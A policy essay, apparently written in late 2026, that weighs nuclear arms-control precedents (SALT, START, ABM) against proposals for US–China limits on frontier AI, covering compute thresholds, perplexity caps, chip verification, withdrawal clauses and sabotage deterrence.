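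The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are loose. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the treaties that built up independent inspection, but SALT had no inspectors. INF and START had inspectors, but they worked for the two rival governments, not for an outside body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Wan and colleagues give as their example. They also count each agreement once, whether it covered a minor weapon or thousands of warheads. Their figures show how often governments accepted oversight, but not how many weapons they would have built without an agreement.

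## Limits between AI powers: where the precedent holds and fails

The United States and China lead in AI. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said they both thought guardrails for AI were good, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. By early December, the two presidents had not agreed on what to limit. Supporters and opponents of a stronger agreement both appeal to the nuclear treaties. Those treaties are a useful precedent for deciding what to count and how to build up inspections. They are much less useful for dealing with software, which satellites cannot photograph, and with companies, which worked on the nuclear arsenals only on behalf of governments.

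### Diplomacy in late 2026

In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 listed the events each side had to report. China's record of not answering calls is another reason for such a list.

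After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and three days before the meeting his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

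Other governments have asked for more. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

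### What to count

SALT limited launchers because satellites could count them, and the two countries then competed by adding warheads. Any limit on AI also has to apply to something measurable that stands in for the danger.

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is deliberately low. Two models already available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train.

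Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computation. If they triple its effect each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what 27 × 10^24 operations achieve today, over five times the amount used for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research into AI algorithms. This closes the gap in principle, but research needs far less equipment than training and is much harder to observe. In 1972 a Soviet negotiator objected to prohibiting "something unknown", and a ban on discoveries that nobody has made would be open to the same objection.

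OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring the models instead. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

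exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model more capable without improving its predictions. Kaplan's objection resembles Gerard Smith's 1969 warning that limiting only some weapons would divert the arms race into whatever remained legal. Kaplan did publish Anthropic's own perplexity figures, whereas the Soviet government did not publish figures for its missiles in 1972.

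| What an agreement counts | How outsiders could check it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, as in SALT | Satellite photographs | Warheads and accuracy |
| AI chips | Sales records, power use, inspections | Faster chips, better algorithms |
| Training computation | Monitoring chips while they run | Better algorithms and data |
| Perplexity | Testing the model on agreed text | Abilities gained in other ways |

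START offers a partial remedy because it combined limits on launchers, warheads and throw-weight, so that a country could not easily evade all of them at once. An AI agreement could similarly combine a limit on computation with tests of what finished models can do. But rules for counting warheads worked because both sides knew what a warhead was, and AI developers do not yet agree on which abilities to test for or how to test for them.

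### How to check

A missile silo was hard to hide because it took months to dig, and it had only one purpose. A large data center is also hard to hide, because it needs a big building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. But satellite images cannot show whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy and move.

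The size of a hidden cluster determines how much computing it can do. The table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The draft treaty would allow at most 16 such chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At that price, a government could buy 1,000 chips for about $31 million and break the limit within a month. Training a much larger model would take many more chips, which would be easier to find. Similarly, New START's inspections could miss a few extra warheads but probably not hundreds. Better algorithms would make small hidden clusters more dangerous every year, whereas an extra warhead did not grow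 more dangerous over time.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. Under weaker systems, international inspectors checked only the nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Baker concludes that verifying AI agreements could be about as difficult as tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips and then start with a limited system they can expand. Nuclear inspections expanded in this way, covering intermediate-range missile bases before strategic ones. By his rough estimate, inspecting large data centers would cost no more than inspecting civilian nuclear sites.

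The record is somewhat less reassuring than "no known major failures" suggests. It would not include undetected violations. Detection also did not make Russia give up the 9M729 missile, and inspections work only while a government lets inspectors in.

A later report with a larger team, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes how monitoring might work for rules on thousands of chips running for months. A government would declare what its chips had done. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declaration was true, that the models passed any required tests, and that no chips or data centers were missing from it. The report proposes six layers of evidence:

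- security features inside the chips that record what they run;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard the chips are working, combined with repeats of part of the computation on trusted machines;
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

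The first three need technology that engineers have not finished or tested. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until research makes substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, and the combined chance of detection depends heavily on that. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). But a government that chose a few loyal engineers and isolated them would weaken all three at once. In the worst case, the combined chance would stay near 40 percent.

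Coe and Vaynman's condition that inspections must not reveal too much is harder to satisfy for AI than for missiles. An inspector could count the covered warheads on a Russian missile without learning how to build one. Checking how a company trained a model may require access to its code, its data and the model itself, and anyone who copied the model would have the whole product. Both of Baker's papers therefore emphasize methods that confirm compliance without showing inspectors the contents. The American sensor for the Soviet missile plant is a modest precedent, but nobody has yet shown that such methods can work for a large AI system whose owner is trying to cheat.

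### When to act

A ban on MIRVs had its best chance before the United States finished testing them in 1970. Scher and colleagues see a similar deadline for AI. They want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because such systems might improve themselves within months or a few years. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more widely chips will spread and the more companies will be able to make them.

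The comparison shows why the timing of a test ban matters, but not how late an AI test ban could safely come. The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missile tests from outside, and an untested MIRV was unreliable. AI companies, by contrast, test their models privately, and a training run looks much like other computing. A rival might learn that a company had passed an important threshold only when the company used or released the model, and by then a test ban could not take the ability away.

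The country that is ahead also has less reason to stop. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, and says the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A freeze would let the United States keep its better models while stopping China from catching up, much as the freeze Johnson proposed in 1964 would have preserved American missile superiority. But Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as a disadvantage of their treaty, since the United States could no longer use its chips to extend that lead. Each government could therefore believe that it was giving up more than the other.

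Fear might overcome this problem. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led to quick cooperation between rivals, and suggest that an AI near miss or an attack using AI might do the same. The hotline opened within a year of that crisis, but it was a simple telegraph link. Chip monitoring would take years to develop, so governments that began only after a crisis might be unable to verify the agreement they suddenly wanted.

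### Whom to bind

The United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons they limited. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a treaty between governments would need domestic laws requiring those companies to comply. UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that AI companies must be held accountable, comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Civilian nuclear inspections are a better precedent than SALT for regulating companies, because inspectors regularly check power plants and other facilities that companies run.

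An agreement among companies, as OpenAI proposes, would not need a treaty or a two-thirds Senate vote, but it would not cover any company that preferred to keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but even if the real times are twice as long, a two-country agreement would face new competitors sooner than SALT did.

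The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which could admit other states later. The two countries would offer members security and access to AI, and use sanctions or other pressure against states that refused to join. This arrangement is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers promoted together, than to SALT. The draft also relies on the fact that few companies make advanced chips, an advantage nuclear negotiators lacked when they sought to limit missiles. American export controls could erode that advantage. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy while China tried to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors would have to track a second supply chain, controlled by the Chinese government.

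### How to leave

The nuclear treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but they did not define when the danger would be over. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that set specific conditions for lifting its limits once it had achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal |
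|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| START I | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |

An AI treaty needs to say when its limits would end, because they would also hold back useful technology. According to Finke, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require three things before the limits are lifted: an expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong measures against misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. These conditions fit the treaty's purpose, but a government could block the project to keep the limits in place, or lobby the experts to end them.

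Finke prefers to postpone the decision. Governments would apply the limits at once and create an organization to propose conditions for relaxing them. If they could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke acknowledges that companies might build up their resources to prepare for the end of a fixed term. Another weakness of a fixed term, as New START shows, is that a treaty can expire because the governments are not talking to each other, whatever they think of its limits.

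Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a large data center so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The notice period gives members less protection from each other. Adding warheads to submarines would take the United States many months, but a country with 100,000 monitored chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit within a day of leaving. The notice would help only if the other members used it to negotiate or to prepare their own training runs, and those preparations would restart the race before the treaty ended.

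Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could develop advanced AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is an odd model, since it let members withdraw after about 14 years without giving a reason, and Japan did. A country that wants to leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause can also stop complying, as Russia did with New START's inspections.

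### Sabotage and the case for limiting defenses

The ABM Treaty kept both countries open to retaliation so that neither would have reason to strike first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, first covertly or by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers. They wanted governments to make this deterrence more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities.

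*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One difference is that a government can wait to retaliate until after a nuclear attack, which everyone can see. Sabotage works only before the rival finishes its AI project, so a government may have to decide on poor evidence. Because each side gains by acting early, the situation is more like the 1950s, when bombers were exposed to attack, than the later period of protected missiles. A copied model could also survive the loss of the data center that trained it.

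A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its chips, spread them out and guard them heavily, which would make verification harder. The draft treaty would instead gather chips into known facilities so that inspectors could monitor them, but a government might fear that this would give its rival a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk for their missile bases, but they had submarines that could retaliate if the bases were destroyed.

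Limiting defenses is also less practical for AI. Two governments could give up missile interceptors without exposing themselves to other kinds of attack. But the computer security that keeps out a rival's saboteurs also keeps out criminals and terrorists who might steal a dangerous model, so an agreement to weaken it would make everyone less safe. The ABM argument applies more directly to AI that could help find submarines or disable command systems, because such AI could weaken the retaliatory forces that the ABM Treaty protected. Governments could discuss limits on that kind of AI separately from limits on AI in general.

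### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg argued in July 2026 that AI arms control would be a disastrous mistake. Much in the nuclear record can support that conclusion. Moscow spent years denying that the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile were violations. Neither changed the military balance much, because both countries kept thousands of other weapons, but a secret AI project might change it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger gain from cheating requires a better chance of catching it, and AI combines a larger gain with weaker monitoring.

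Compliance could also burden one side more than the other. American companies have shareholders, courts, journalists and employees who can speak in public, so a large secret violation would be hard to conceal. The Chinese government can punish whistleblowers and control the press. The personnel-based methods that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready would therefore probably work better against the United States than against China. An honest American government could give up its lead while China kept working in secret. Even if both countries complied, they would lose medical, scientific and economic benefits. Scher and colleagues concede many of these drawbacks, including the risk of leaks through inspections and some risk of helping authoritarian governments.

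Better monitoring could answer part of this objection, and chip-based methods would depend less on whether employees could speak freely. The draft treaty also lets people keep using existing AI, so the loss would be limited to future benefits. The remaining disagreement is about which danger is greater. If the greater danger is that a hostile government gets the most powerful AI first, an American lead offers real protection, and a treaty might surrender that lead. If it is that developers lose control of the AI they build, being first offers no protection, and a rival's secret project would endanger the rival too. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperformed humans at everything. Concern about losing control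 is therefore not fringe, but the survey doesn't measure how likely that danger is.

Nuclear weapons may be a poor comparison for AI. Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do, while the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts. Strategic missiles had almost no civilian use, and once each side could destroy the other, more of them brought little benefit. More capable AI might keep bringing large gains, and companies can sell it. Governments could therefore give up much more by limiting AI than they did under SALT, when they limited weapons they did not want to use.

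Baker's study suggests that dual-use technology can be controlled, because nearly every country accepts inspection of civilian nuclear material and limits on a technology that also produces electricity. But most of those countries agreed not to acquire weapons they did not have, while the five recognized nuclear powers kept theirs. An AI treaty between the United States and China would require the two leading AI powers to restrain themselves. The closest precedents for that are still SALT and START, and neither required the superpowers to stop all progress in the technology they were competing over.
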